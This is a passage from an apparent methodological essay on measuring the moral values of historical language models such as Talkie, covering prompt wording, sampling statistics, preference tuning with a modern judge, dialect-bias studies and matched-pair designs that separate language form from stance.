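The researchers wrote two to five stems for each question and tested them with randomness turned off, so that Talkie always chose the most likely next token. Talkie read "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as about childbirth. Today the phrase usually refers to abortion, but birth also literally ends a pregnancy. Such a misreading is easy to miss because it can still produce a sensible verdict. If Talkie had answered "natural", an evaluator who looked only at that word would have recorded approval of abortion.

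The final stem says "deliberately end a pregnancy", which prevents the misreading. But people often use *deliberately* when describing offences, so the word may also make the verdict harsher. One could test this by adding *deliberately* to another stem, such as the one about limiting the number of children, and seeing how much the answers change.

Other failures were more obvious. When a stem about public relief began with the amount spent, Talkie completed it with an adjective of quantity, such as *large*. It continued one version of the question about married women's work with a verb, whatever prompt the researchers tried. A human reader would notice that these are not moral judgements, but a program that sorts adjectives into positive and negative might count them as such.

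These problems arose with questions that the researchers had picked for a period model and reworded by hand. A standard modern questionnaire, used unchanged, would probably cause more of them.

Asking for a reason helps, since a remark about motherhood would have exposed the childbirth reading. But Talkie's reasons also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the sentence continued with "because", Talkie repeated its verdict as the reason. An instruction to avoid circular reasoning didn't help, and words from the instruction appeared in the answers. Yakura and colleagues solved the problem by ending the sentence after the verdict and starting a new one with "The reason is that".

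In the final procedure, Talkie first completed the stem with a one-word judgement. It then received a second prompt containing that judgement and a request for a reason of at most twelve words. The reason therefore justifies a judgement Talkie had already given. It can show how Talkie understood the question, but it is weak evidence of what led to the judgement.

### What 25 samples can show

The researchers sampled 25 answers to each stem from Talkie at a temperature of 1, so each token was drawn with the probability the model assigned to it. The reasons almost never repeated, so only the direction of the verdict could have a majority.

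If a model disapproves with probability $p$, the share of disapproving answers in $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 25 samples and a $p$ near one half, that is 10 percentage points. A model that disapproves 60 per cent of the time would give mostly approving answers in about 15 per cent of 25-sample sets. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, some answers approved and others disapproved. For questions like these, the share of disapproving answers is more informative than which answer is more common, and measuring that share well takes more than 25 samples.

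The experiment needed one fixed answer per question, so Yakura and colleagues read the samples and chose one. An answer had to be coherent and not circular. They then favoured answers on the majority side that present-day readers could understand and participants could plausibly guess. They changed no wording, but choosing answers that are easy to understand today removes some of the period form. The chosen answers probably make Talkie look more modern and more consistent than the full set of samples would.

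### When the modern model declines to answer

In 94 of 300 initial answers (31 per cent), GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a position. The researchers then restricted its first response to two options, for and against. GPT-5.5 also tended to use the same verdict word every time it answered a given question, so the researchers picked from all the words it had used for that question and avoided repeating a word across questions.

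A forced choice discards information about a model's values because it excludes "neither", which is a legitimate stance. Participants could select it when they predicted a model's answer. A model might decline to take a side in 80 per cent of its answers, approve in 15 per cent and disapprove in 5 per cent. If a forced choice kept the same ratio of approval to disapproval, the model would appear to approve three times out of four.

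The 94 evasive answers could also affect the comparison with Talkie, depending on how they were distributed. If the 300 answers were split evenly among the twelve questions, with 25 each, the evasive ones could make up nearly all the answers to four questions. GPT-5.5's position on those four would then come almost entirely from the forced choice. The effect would be much smaller if the evasive answers were spread evenly across all twelve.

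How often a model declines to give an opinion is also weak evidence of the opinions in its training text. Companies train assistants like GPT-5.5 to be careful with contested questions, while base models have had no such training. Two models could therefore learn the same opinions from their text and still differ greatly in how often they take sides.

### Opposite sides on ten of twelve questions

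These answers put Talkie and GPT-5.5 on opposite sides of ten of the twelve questions. The twelve questions cover married women's paid work, contraception, abortion, premarital sex, same-sex relations, interracial marriage, women in high office, homosexual teachers, capital punishment, physical punishment of children, euthanasia and police permits for guns.

Much of this disagreement is probably real, since a model trained on text from before 1931 and a modern assistant are unlikely to have the same view of same-sex relations. But Yakura and colleagues describe the set as a sample of contested positions, so ten out of twelve is not an estimate for moral questions in general. The count also treats a unanimous verdict and a bare majority alike.

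The original Gallup questions came with results, which provided a rough external check. Talkie took the same side as the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight polls 36 per cent of the time. The 1962 abortion poll asked about particular cases, while the stem is general. Excluding that question leaves five matches out of seven, which coin tosses would equal or beat 23 per cent of the time.

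A model that disapproves of everything would be another useful baseline. A model may well learn from sermons and advice books that a sentence about someone's conduct usually ends in blame. A model that always disapproves would match the majority in every poll where most people disapproved, whatever the subject.

The three mismatches aren't strong evidence against Talkie either. Gallup began polling in 1935, after Talkie's cutoff, and some of Talkie's training text is a century older than that, so opinion could have changed in between. The people Gallup interviewed also weren't the people who wrote the books. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the polls as evidence about the model's "voice", not as a test against opinion in 1930.

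### A likely answer can be on the wrong side

In the experiment, participants tried to guess how their assigned model would complete a stem, and a language model scored their guesses from 0 to 5. A guess on the same side with essentially the same reason got 5, one on the same side with a different reason got 3, and one on the opposite side got 1. The scoring model was instructed to ignore fluency, period style and modern vocabulary. When three people tested the rubric on 60 answers, they agreed exactly on 58 per cent, and their scores never differed by more than one point.

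Yakura and colleagues then compared these scores for 2,220 guesses with two automatic measures. The scores correlated at 0.547 with embedding similarity between the guess and the model's actual answer. They correlated at only −0.112 with the guess's average surprise per token under Talkie's base version, meaning that better guesses tended to be slightly less surprising.

Three guesses about Talkie show why the second correlation can be so weak. The last column converts the published values to bits.

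| Topic | Participant's guess | Talkie's verdict | Embedding similarity | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty for murder | "fair, because it is to punish the murderer" | justifiable | 0.664 | 4.3 bits |
| Spanking a child | "not a good practice" | justifiable | 0.248 | 3.7 bits |
| Interracial marriage | "is bad because of tainted bloodline" | unsuccessful | 0.275 | 10.5 bits |

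Of the three guesses, the one about spanking is the least surprising, even though it is on the wrong side. The guess about interracial marriage is on the right side but is by far the most surprising, probably in part because the participant typed "is" after a stem that already ended in "is".

A model may also answer a moral question with a prediction. Talkie called interracial marriages "unsuccessful", which literally means that they will fail, and gave as its reason that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". A reader can reasonably classify this as disapproval, but the researchers had excluded questions that ask for predictions because a prediction isn't a moral judgement.

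The correlation of −0.112 overstates the separation between stance and likelihood. About half the participants were guessing GPT-5.5's answers, but the researchers used Talkie's probabilities for everyone. There is no particular reason why an accurate guess about a modern model's opinion should be likely under a model from 1930. It would be more informative to calculate the correlation only for participants who guessed Talkie's answers, and to run the same analysis on the models' own answers.

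Form and stance were also hard to separate in the participants' writing. Even on first guesses, before any feedback, the Talkie group's sentences had a surprisal under Talkie about 0.7 bits per token lower than the GPT-5.5 group's. The Talkie group had already chatted briefly with the model and knew its date. They may have picked up its phrasing, or their sentences may have been more likely because they expressed older opinions.

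### Why GPT-5.5 is a weaker comparison than the modern twin

Yakura and colleagues set four requirements for experiments of this kind, which they call historical grounding, temporal integrity, interaction specification and comparative attribution.

Historical grounding means stating which texts the model learned from and what it can represent. Replacing GPT-5.5 with the modern twin would make the modern side of the comparison easier to examine, because the twin was trained on a public collection of text, but the change wouldn't fill the gaps in Talkie's corpus.

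Temporal integrity requires that no later information enter the system people use, whether through the training data, the prompts or a safety filter. The paper describes the deployed Talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another. The conversations may have used the tuned version while the fixed answers came from the base model. If so, the two parts of the experiment differed in their exposure to modern influence.

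Interaction specification is meant to keep a study's design from creating the contrast it reports. This is difficult with GPT-5.5, which needed a forced choice and a special rule for selecting words. The twin is a base model, so an evaluator could give it and the base version of Talkie the same stems, draw the same number of samples from each, and keep "neither" as an option for both. The twin would probably also be less evasive than GPT-5.5.

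The strongest reason to use the twin is that its differences from Talkie would be easier to attribute to a cause. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.5 differs from Talkie in size, training, style, capability and predictability as well as cutoff. They recommend the twin for future work and suggest that it could hold size, style and capability more constant. They are right about size but seem optimistic about style, because the twin is trained on web pages and will write like them. An evaluator who uses the twin still has to separate the opinions in the training text from its form.

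Perceived moral decline over the past century, measured as the difference between two seven-point ratings, shrank by 0.87 points among people who talked with Talkie and by 0.08 among those who talked with GPT-5.5. This is the experiment's main result, and it doesn't depend on identifying Talkie's values. In free conversation, participants often challenged Talkie for endorsing equality in general while judging particular groups unfavourably. A questionnaire limited to equality in general would therefore have made Talkie look much more modern than its answers on specific cases suggest.

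### Tuning with a modern judge

Conversational models are easier to question, but teaching a period model to converse can introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made instruction data because it would have given Talkie modern knowledge, style and expectations of how an assistant behaves.

They began with requests and answers based on old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. The examples they show date from 1859 to 1914. These sources keep the language old, but the etiquette manuals and fables, like the catechisms in TypewriterLM's tuning data, may make the model sound more certain about questions of conduct.

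The next step was direct preference optimisation. Talkie answered synthetic prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model made by Anthropic, judged the answers. Training then made the preferred answer $y^+$ more likely relative to the rejected answer $y^-$. In its standard form, the method minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

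$x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this step. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_0$.

The formula uses the probabilities of whole answers, so it can't separate the quality the judge was looking for from the other differences between the two answers. If the answers Claude prefers tend to contain lists, Talkie learns to write lists. If they tend to present both sides of a dispute, Talkie learns to do that too, and an evaluator could mistake the habit for tolerance in the old books.

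The first of these effects occurred in an earlier Talkie with 7 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues report that it came out of this training "speaking in listicles", in the style of list-based web articles. Claude's average rating of the released model's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round of training used selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. The team accepts that modern feedback inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic and hopes to use period base models as judges in future.

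Unlike lists, a change in attitudes is not easy to notice. *Chronologic* measures style separately from substance, but a style measure like this would not reveal the change either.

Giving the base and conversational versions of Talkie the same stems would show how much the whole process changed its verdicts. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because the etiquette manuals could make the verdicts stricter while Claude's preferences could make them milder.

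Kocur argues that suppressing the prejudice in his Polish models would make them less valuable for historical research. A judge that regularly picks the less offensive of two answers could suppress that prejudice even if nobody decided to.

### Answers made only of old words

Luo and colleagues took a stricter approach with TypewriterLM. They argue that removing modern facts is not enough, because modern influence can remain in the language itself. Their rule therefore restricts the vocabulary of every answer used in tuning. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in a source passage $p$ from before the cutoff, and $A$ is a short list of function words such as *the* and *thou*, an answer $y$ is acceptable only if

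$$\text{words}(y)\subseteq V(p)\cup A$$

Any numbers must also come from the passage. A program rejects answers that break the rule, with some allowance for word endings, hyphens and scanning errors. It would reject an answer about a woman's "lifestyle choices" unless both words occurred in the old passage.

The rule guards well against modern vocabulary, but it checks only an answer's words, not what the answer asserts. If a passage said "It is not right that a wife should be denied her wages," the answer "It is right that a wife should be denied her wages" would use only words from the passage but reverse its meaning. The rule also allows old words with new meanings. If a farming manual used *broadcast* for scattering seed, an answer could use it for radio.

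The rule also doesn't control which acceptable answers end up in the training set. To build a set of 1,000 examples, Luo and colleagues had a language model rank the candidates by quality and by how well they made sense on their own, and kept the best. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each answer, and people reviewed the questions for historical coherence and leaked knowledge.

An invented example shows how ranking could change the attitudes in such a set. Of 10,000 candidate answers about conduct, 6,000 are stern and 4,000 are mild. The judge keeps 5 per cent of the stern answers and 10 per cent of the mild ones, perhaps because it scores the mild ones higher for clarity. That leaves 300 stern answers and 400 mild ones, so the stern share falls from 60 to 43 per cent, although every answer passes the vocabulary test.

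The modern questions teach TypewriterLM to respond to present-day phrasing with period language, which makes it easier to interview. But whoever writes the questions decides which question each passage answers. A paragraph on household economy could become a reply to "How should a family save money?" or to "What is a wife's duty?", and the second would teach the model something about wives that the paragraph's author may not have intended.

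For a larger set of 287,860 examples, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to write the questions, which reduces the modern influence on their wording. But it learned to write them from the thousand examples with Claude's questions, and a language model again filtered the results. Comparing the stances in the accepted and rejected answers would show whether either round of selection favoured one side, without further training.

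## Can the same statement be put in old and modern form without changing its meaning?

Many of the checks described so far need a matched pair, two texts meant to say the same thing in different surface forms. If they do say the same thing, only their form can explain a difference in score. Dialect researchers have used such pairs far more than anyone working on old text.

### The matched-guise method

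Sociolinguists have long used the matched-guise technique, in which they play people recordings in two languages or dialects and ask them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". Neither version mentions race.

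They put each tweet $t$ into a prompt $v$, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of a trait word $x$, such as *lazy*, as the continuation. The score for a trait is the average log ratio over all $n$ pairs:

$$q(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid v(t_i^{\text{dialect}}))}{P(x\mid v(t_i^{\text{standard}}))}$$

If *lazy* has a probability of 0.02 after the dialect version and 0.01 after the standard one, the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. A positive average means the model associates the trait more strongly with the dialect.

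This design avoids two of the problems with scoring answers by probability. The score doesn't include the tweet's own probability, so unusual spelling can't lower the score by adding tokens. The same trait word appears in the numerator and denominator of the ratio, so its general frequency cancels out.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4, so their figures describe systems now several generations old. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most strongly with the dialect included *ignorant*, *lazy* and *stupid*. All three were among the five adjectives that participants in studies from 1933 and 1951 most often chose for African Americans. When the researchers named African Americans openly, the models' associations were much more favourable.

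In imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, the models chose death over a life sentence in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. These rates combine results from matched pairs of tweets with results from tweets that differed in meaning, but the two sets gave broadly consistent results.

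Hofmann and colleagues found that models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English could not be explained by a bad response to unusual text in general. They tested Appalachian English and randomly corrupted text, and neither accounted for the stereotypes. Larger models predicted African American English better than smaller ones did, yet showed stronger covert prejudice against its speakers. So even if a model has low perplexity on old spelling, the spelling may still affect its judgements.

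### Later dialect studies

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, used GPT-4o to translate 350 Wikipedia texts from seven dialects into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. They then showed ten models both versions, presented as the work of two writers, and had the models assign adjectives to one or the other. The bias score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every adjective followed the stereotype and 0 means no pattern.

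The experiment covered six traits, and the models were given either a writing sample or a label such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". Of the 120 combinations of model, trait and method, 113 showed significant bias. With writing samples, GPT-5 Mini's score for *uneducated* in the adjective task was 1.0, the maximum. In a second task, the models decided, for example, which writer should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker, and 117 of 120 combinations showed significant bias. Corrupting about half the words of the standard text produced less bias than dialect did for every trait except friendliness.

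Two measures can give different results even when the pairs are well matched. Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions agreed with this, but most of the significant results in the adjective task showed the opposite.

The label usually had a stronger effect than the dialect itself, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found for race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) also found that labels often increased bias. It had three models rate the tweets in the same 2,019 pairs on twelve traits from 1 to 5, either separately or side by side. Its main measure is Cohen's $d$, the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For DeepSeek-V3, side-by-side rating raised $d$ by 52 per cent on average and increased the number of traits with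 a $d$ above 0.5 from eight to eleven. Showing a model both versions at once may therefore exaggerate the effect of form.

When the models rated tweets separately, the largest differences were in articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. Kondapally and colleagues asked for ratings of the tweet, not its author, and sophistication is partly a matter of style. Asking how stern an old passage is would be similarly ambiguous, since the answer could describe the prose or the opinion.

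### Judging the writer and judging the question

These experiments show that form alone can change how a model judges a speaker, but they don't measure the model's own stance on a moral question. A period model could associate *shew* and *publick* with learned writers and still give the same answer about married women's work in either spelling.

To measure stance, an evaluator can keep the log ratio but ask about the act instead of the writer. The text $t$ would be a neutral account, such as "A married woman took a post as a clerk", and the prompt would continue with "This was". The tendency to condemn is then

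$$b(t)=\log_2\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid v(t))}{P(\text{right}\mid v(t))}$$

and the effect of form is $b(t_{\text{old}})-b(t_{\text{modern}})$. Suppose *wrong* is four times as likely as *right* after the old version and twice as likely after the modern one. The values are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the form contributes 1 bit. The model condemns the act in both versions, which suggests a stable stance, though its apparent strength depends on the wording.

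### A ladder of versions

A single pair can't show which layer of surface form matters. An evaluator can instead write a series of versions that changes one layer at a time, as in this invented example.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | No honest houshold ought to suffer a fallen woman to enter therein, nor to shew her any countenance. |
| Normalised spelling | No honest household ought to suffer a fallen woman to enter therein, nor to show her any countenance. |
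| Modernised vocabulary | No respectable household ought to allow a woman who has had sex outside marriage to enter it, nor to show her any support. |
| Modernised syntax | A respectable household should not support a woman who has had sex outside marriage or allow her to enter. |

If $S_0$ to $S_3$ are the scores of the four versions, the total difference is the sum of the steps:

$$S_0-S_3=(S_0-S_1)+(S_1-S_2)+(S_2-S_3)$$

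Suppose a judge scores the four versions 80, 79, 58 and 56 for condemnation of the woman. Modernising the spelling then lowers the score by 1 point, the vocabulary by 21 and the syntax by 2. The vocabulary drop is ambiguous, because the old words may have sounded harsher or the new ones may have removed a judgement the writer made. A fifth version that modernises every word except *fallen woman* would show how much of that drop comes from the phrase. If it scored 77, the phrase would account for 19 of the 21 points and the other words for 2.

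The measured contributions of syntax and vocabulary can depend on which the evaluator modernises first, so it helps to try both orders on some sentences. Perplexity is a poor way to judge the partly modernised versions, since Levchenko found that partly normalised text can be harder to predict per token. The transcription of the original also needs checking against the page, because transcription software sometimes modernises words without marking the change.

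It is safer to start from real old text than to ask a language model to write some. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) uses a language model to add versions in two Nigerian varieties of English to 260 pairs of tweets. Two native speakers checked the meaning and authenticity, but the researchers acknowledge that the sentences reflect what a model has learned about these varieties. In *Chronologic*, Underwood's team noticed that recent models exaggerate the differences between old and modern prose. The models use *thee* and *thou* where they don't belong, and they can make female characters excessively pious. If an evaluator used such a model to write the Victorian half of a pair, the halves could differ in values, such as piety, as well as style.

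### Checking that the stance survives

A language model asked to modernise a real text may also change its voice. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. Even when the prompt only said to rewrite the story, all three used fewer first-person pronouns, replaced explicit reasons with abstractions, and moved from telling events as the narrator lived them towards looking back from a distance. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made these changes 32 per cent smaller but didn't alter their direction. Old letters modernised this way could lose some of their force even if every opinion were kept.

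Embedding similarity would not have revealed the problem. Van Nuenen found average similarities of 0.84 to 0.90 between the stories and their rewrites, against 0.22 for random pairs, and took this as confirmation that the content was intact. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) reports a similarity of 0.92 between tweets in African American English and their human translations into standard English, but a higher similarity, 0.956, for standard English with randomly swapped characters. A high similarity therefore doesn't show that a condemnation is as strong in the rewrite as in the original.

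Human readers can judge stance directly. *AuthorMix* (2026), a study of style transfer, includes a form for rating rewritten passages from nineteenth-century novels. Readers see the original beside the rewrite and say whether the meaning is fully preserved, partly preserved or substantially changed. For stance, it would be better to show each reader only one version, without saying which, and ask whether the writer approves, disapproves or does neither, and how strongly. Readers who see both versions may decide that they are "basically the same" and overlook a loss of force.

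A small study can miss a real difference, so a statistical test that finds none isn't enough. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a shift is acceptable, say a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 passages give a margin of error of about 0.2, so the average shift would have to be 0.05 or less to stay safely within that limit. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, so Kondapally and colleagues also report the average absolute difference.

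Blind raters are not a neutral standard, though, because language form changes what people think of a speaker. The matched-guise technique is used to measure this effect. Readers today may find an old sentence sterner only because it sounds like a sermon.

Another check is back-translation, in which someone who hasn't seen the original turns the modern version back into old language. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright, used manual back-translation to check modernised Dutch literature. The reviewers required the events, characters and relations to stay the same but allowed synonyms and paraphrase. That suits a study of literary imitation, but a version that replaced *fallen woman* with *woman* could pass. Back-translation can also hide this loss of meaning. If the modern version has only *woman*, a translator who knows the period may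 still write *fallen woman* because Victorians would have said it.

Period specialists are the best judges of what a word implied at the time. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, compared GPT-5.5's labels with their own on 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. For six emotions, the model's average accuracy was 0.94, but its F1 score, which is harder to inflate when most paragraphs lack an emotion, was only 0.69. For irony, F1 was 0.60. Irony matters especially for stance, because a judge that misses it will record mockery as praise. The three economic historians acknowledge they can't prove their own labels were better, but when they read two paragraphs closely, they found that the model had misunderstood the context and the rhetoric.

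In another exercise, Johansen and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 modern texts in the styles of successively earlier periods. A modern emotion classifier did steadily worse as the style got older, which they attribute to the archaic language. But they kept the emotion label of the modern text for every rewrite, so some of the decline could come from rewrites that changed the emotion. Blind ratings of the rewritten texts would show how much of the decline came from such changes.

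Specialists can't read thousands of pairs, but they can check a random sample and use it to correct an automatic judge. If $f$ is the judge's score and $y$ the specialists' score, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta=\text{mean}_{\text{unchecked}}(f)-\text{mean}_{\text{checked}}(f-y)$$

Suppose the judge estimates that modernisation weakens condemnation by an average of 0.10 points in 4,800 unchecked pairs. In the 200 pairs that specialists also checked, the judge measures an average loss of 0.08 and the specialists measure 0.20. The judge therefore underestimates the loss by 0.12, and adding this to 0.10 gives a corrected figure of 0.22.

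Johansen and colleagues demonstrate a correction of this kind on Stockholm tax records from 1920. Software that guessed gender from names was right 81 per cent of the time, but its guesses gave a gender gap in income of 0.713 log points instead of 0.822. Correcting the estimate with the true gender of 326 people raised it to 0.814.

Without human readers, the checking can become circular. Devereaux (2026) warns in *Success Without Measure* that the steps that make texts scoreable also determine the evidence researchers use to judge the scoring. If one language model modernises the texts and a similar one confirms that nothing has changed, both may miss the same judgements.

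### Words that contain a verdict

All these checks assume that a statement has a stance that can be expressed in different words. This is nearly always true for changes in spelling. Writing *shew* instead of *show* doesn't signal approval of anything, even if a model has learned to associate the spelling with certain newspapers.

Modernizing vocabulary can change a statement's meaning. Philosophers call terms like *fallen woman* thick because they describe and evaluate at once. A neutral replacement, such as "a woman who has had sex outside marriage", keeps the description but drops the condemnation. *Disgraced woman* keeps some of the condemnation but no longer says what she did. Replacing *savages* with *indigenous people* removes the contempt, which may be what the evaluator wanted to measure. A model that read the modern version as milder would be correct, because the text is milder.

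The meaning of other words depends on the kind of text. *Illegitimate* may be an insult in a novel but may describe only a child's legal position in a parish record, although the law itself treated such children as inferior. A fixed list of replacements would treat both uses alike.

Keeping the old word can distort the meaning too. Doctors around 1900 used *idiot* and *imbecile* as diagnostic terms, so a doctor who classified a patient as an imbecile wasn't necessarily insulting them. A modernised version that keeps the word adds contempt that the doctor may not have expressed.

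Where no single replacement works, the evaluator can write two modern versions, one that preserves the description and one that preserves the verdict. If their scores differ greatly, the result depends on the choice of translation, and the sentence shouldn't be used as part of a matched pair.

### Doubts about separating language from culture

Underwood's team objects to the separation on broader grounds. Language-model research often treats culture as a list of group differences, such as food, etiquette and values. *Chronologic* accepts an argument by Zhou and colleagues that this teaches models stereotypes about a group but not how to behave like one of its members. It therefore avoids separating cultural difference from other aspects of language, and tests familiar abilities as people exercised them between 1831 and 1930. Even arithmetic was part of the period's culture, since people who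 counted in shillings had to work in mixed units.

This is a good reason to doubt that a questionnaire on ten moral topics captures a period's outlook, but a weaker reason to doubt that a sentence can be respelled without changing its meaning. Style and substance can evidently change to different degrees, as they did when Underwood's team tuned GPT-4.1, even if no one can separate them completely.

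In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau questions what a period model represents. He distinguishes textual, discursive and population-level claims, which need different kinds of support. For example, one could claim that *fallen woman* is a likely phrase in the surviving books, that moralists used it to discuss poverty, or that most Victorians despised the women it described. A perfect set of matched pairs would strengthen the first claim and perhaps the second, but not the third, because rewriting a sentence can't add the views of people who left no text.

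The historian Benjamin Breen, who writes resobscura, doubts that Talkie's answers reflect any particular date. He asked 100 instances of the model what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before its cutoff. One answer named Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. Breen also found that the wording of a prompt could bring out different "chronological layers". A modern-sounding request for a poem produced one close in style to the 1920s, while an older-sounding request produced one with an older rhyme scheme.

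His observation makes every matched pair harder to interpret. If Talkie's answers are more strongly against divorce when the question is in the English of 1840, the old wording may have biased the score. But it may also have led the model to draw on texts from the 1840s, whose writers condemned divorce more strongly. In that case the wording indicates the period, and the difference in scores reflects attitudes in the training text.

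The German study's distinction between using a dialect and naming it suggests a way to test whether a style changes Talkie's verdict by indicating a date or through the wording itself. The evaluator would ask the question in plain wording that suits the whole period, once with the label "written in 1840" and once with "written in 1925", and then ask it in the style of each date without a label. If the labels shifted the verdict about as much as the styles did, the styles would probably be indicating dates. If only the styles shifted it, the wording itself would be the more likely cause. The test would be inconclusive if dates generally had little effect on Talkie's answers, so the evaluator should first check that the labels change its answers to factual questions, such as who is president.

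Whether form can be separated from values depends on the layer of language. An evaluator can normalise spelling in almost any statement, and can often modernise syntax if blind readers detect no change in stance. Words that express a moral judgement should be kept rather than replaced, because the model's choice between them can be used to measure its values. For example, the evaluator could describe a woman's circumstances neutrally and compare how likely the model is to call her *fallen* or *unfortunate*. Victorian writers used both words for such women, so neither is favoured merely for being a period word.

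## How can an evaluator tell a difference in values from a difference in language?

A matched pair lets an evaluator change the language of a question without changing its meaning. To separate values from language, the evaluator also has to change the model without changing the language. Questioning Talkie in the English of 1900 and its modern twin in today's English changes both the model and the language at once.

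### Crossing model, form and stance

For each moral question, the evaluator writes four statements: one that approves and one that disapproves, each in old and in modern form. Both models score all four, which gives eight log-probabilities. The score of model $m$ in form $f$ is

$$s(m,f)=\log_2 P_m(\text{approve}_f\mid q_f)-\log_2 P_m(\text{disapprove}_f\mid q_f)$$

where $q_f$ is the question in the same form as the two statements. A positive score means that the model finds approval more likely. The table gives invented numbers, in bits, for a question about caning schoolchildren.

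| Model and form | Approving statement | Disapproving statement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period model, old form | −20.0 | −21.8 | +1.8 |
| Period model, modern form | −27.0 | −27.6 | +0.6 |
| Modern twin, old form | −33.1 | −34.0 | +0.9 |
| Modern twin, modern form | −18.6 | −18.0 | −0.6 |

The unfamiliar form adds about 6 bits to each statement's surprisal under the period model and about 15 under the twin. These increases are much larger than any of the scores, but they mostly cancel because each score compares two statements in the same form.

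An evaluator who tested each model only in its own form would find a gap of 1.8 − (−0.6) = 2.4 bits, meaning the odds of approval would be about five times as high in the period model. The evaluator can split this gap in two ways, depending on which change comes first. Swapping the models first, with the question still in its old form, lowers the score by 0.9, and modernising the question then lowers it by another 1.5. Modernising the question first lowers the score by 1.2, and swapping the models then lowers it by another 1.2. Averaging the two orders attributes 1.05 bits to the model and 1.35 to the form, so more than half of the apparent difference in values came from the language of the test.

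### What an interaction would mean

The old form raises approval by 1.2 bits in the period model and by 1.5 in the twin. The difference between these effects, −0.3, is the interaction. It is small here, so the gap between the models is similar in both forms (0.9 and 1.2 bits), and the average, 1.05, is a fair summary.

If the interaction is large, meaning that the gap between the models depends heavily on the question's wording, the average could be misleading. A gap of 2.1 bits in old form and zero in modern form also averages 1.05, but it would show only that the models differ on questions in old form. The period model might fail to parse the modern question, or the old wording might shift its answers toward those in texts from an earlier decade.

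A small interaction can also hide a problem. Suppose each model gives a clear verdict only in familiar language. The period model scores +2.0 in old form and +0.2 in modern form, and the twin scores −0.2 in old form and −2.0 in modern form. The interaction is exactly zero, and because each model is less decisive in its less familiar form, old form seems to make both more approving by 1.8 bits.

An evaluator can test whether unfamiliar language merely mutes the verdicts, moving scores closer to zero, by adding questions on which the period model disapproves and the twin approves. If it does, the apparent effect of old form will change sign on these questions. If old wording pulls verdicts towards approval, the effect will keep its sign. Muting can't fully explain the caning example, because the twin's score crosses zero, going from −0.6 to +0.9.

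### Why the model's share may still contain language

The 1.05 bits measure the effect of swapping one training text for another, including differences in spelling, scanning errors and genre. Asking in both forms does not remove the effects of these differences. For example, if old books often used the stock phrase "it is right and proper that", a period model may favour *right* over *wrong* on any subject, however modern the question.

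Liu, who made the Chinese model Lüshi-1840, measured such an effect on predictions of events. He trained smaller models with the same architecture on texts ending at different dates, then tested them on a chronicle of the Qing dynasty. For events after 1840, surprise was 17 per cent higher for the model whose text ended in 1644 than for the one whose text ended in 1840, though neither text was meant to cover those events. He attributes the difference to familiarity with official Qing prose. A comparable difference in a moral test could easily look like a difference in values.

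### Questions on which nothing should differ

A negative control is a test in which the effect under study should be absent. The evaluator can use the same sentence patterns with morally neutral acts, such as "It is right to put on the left boot first" and "It is wrong to put on the left boot first". If the period model and the twin differ by 0.8 bits on average over a hundred such acts, only about 0.25 bits of their 1.05-bit difference on caning is specific to caning.

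Testing the model on neutral statements that match the moral ones in wording and length rules out a general leaning towards one verdict word. It can't rule out a habit that appears only with moral subjects, such as the convention of ending a sermon on conduct with blame. Some acts that seem morally neutral today were matters of etiquette in 1880, so a period specialist should check the neutral statements.

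The published test closest to a crossed design also has no moral content. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They removed questions that depend on knowledge or culture from after 1800, which left 5,362. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite these in 1800s prose style, which yielded 2,048 usable questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

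| Model | Modern wording | Old wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.2 | 41.2 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 66.2 | 54.0 | −12.2 |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 | +3.7 |
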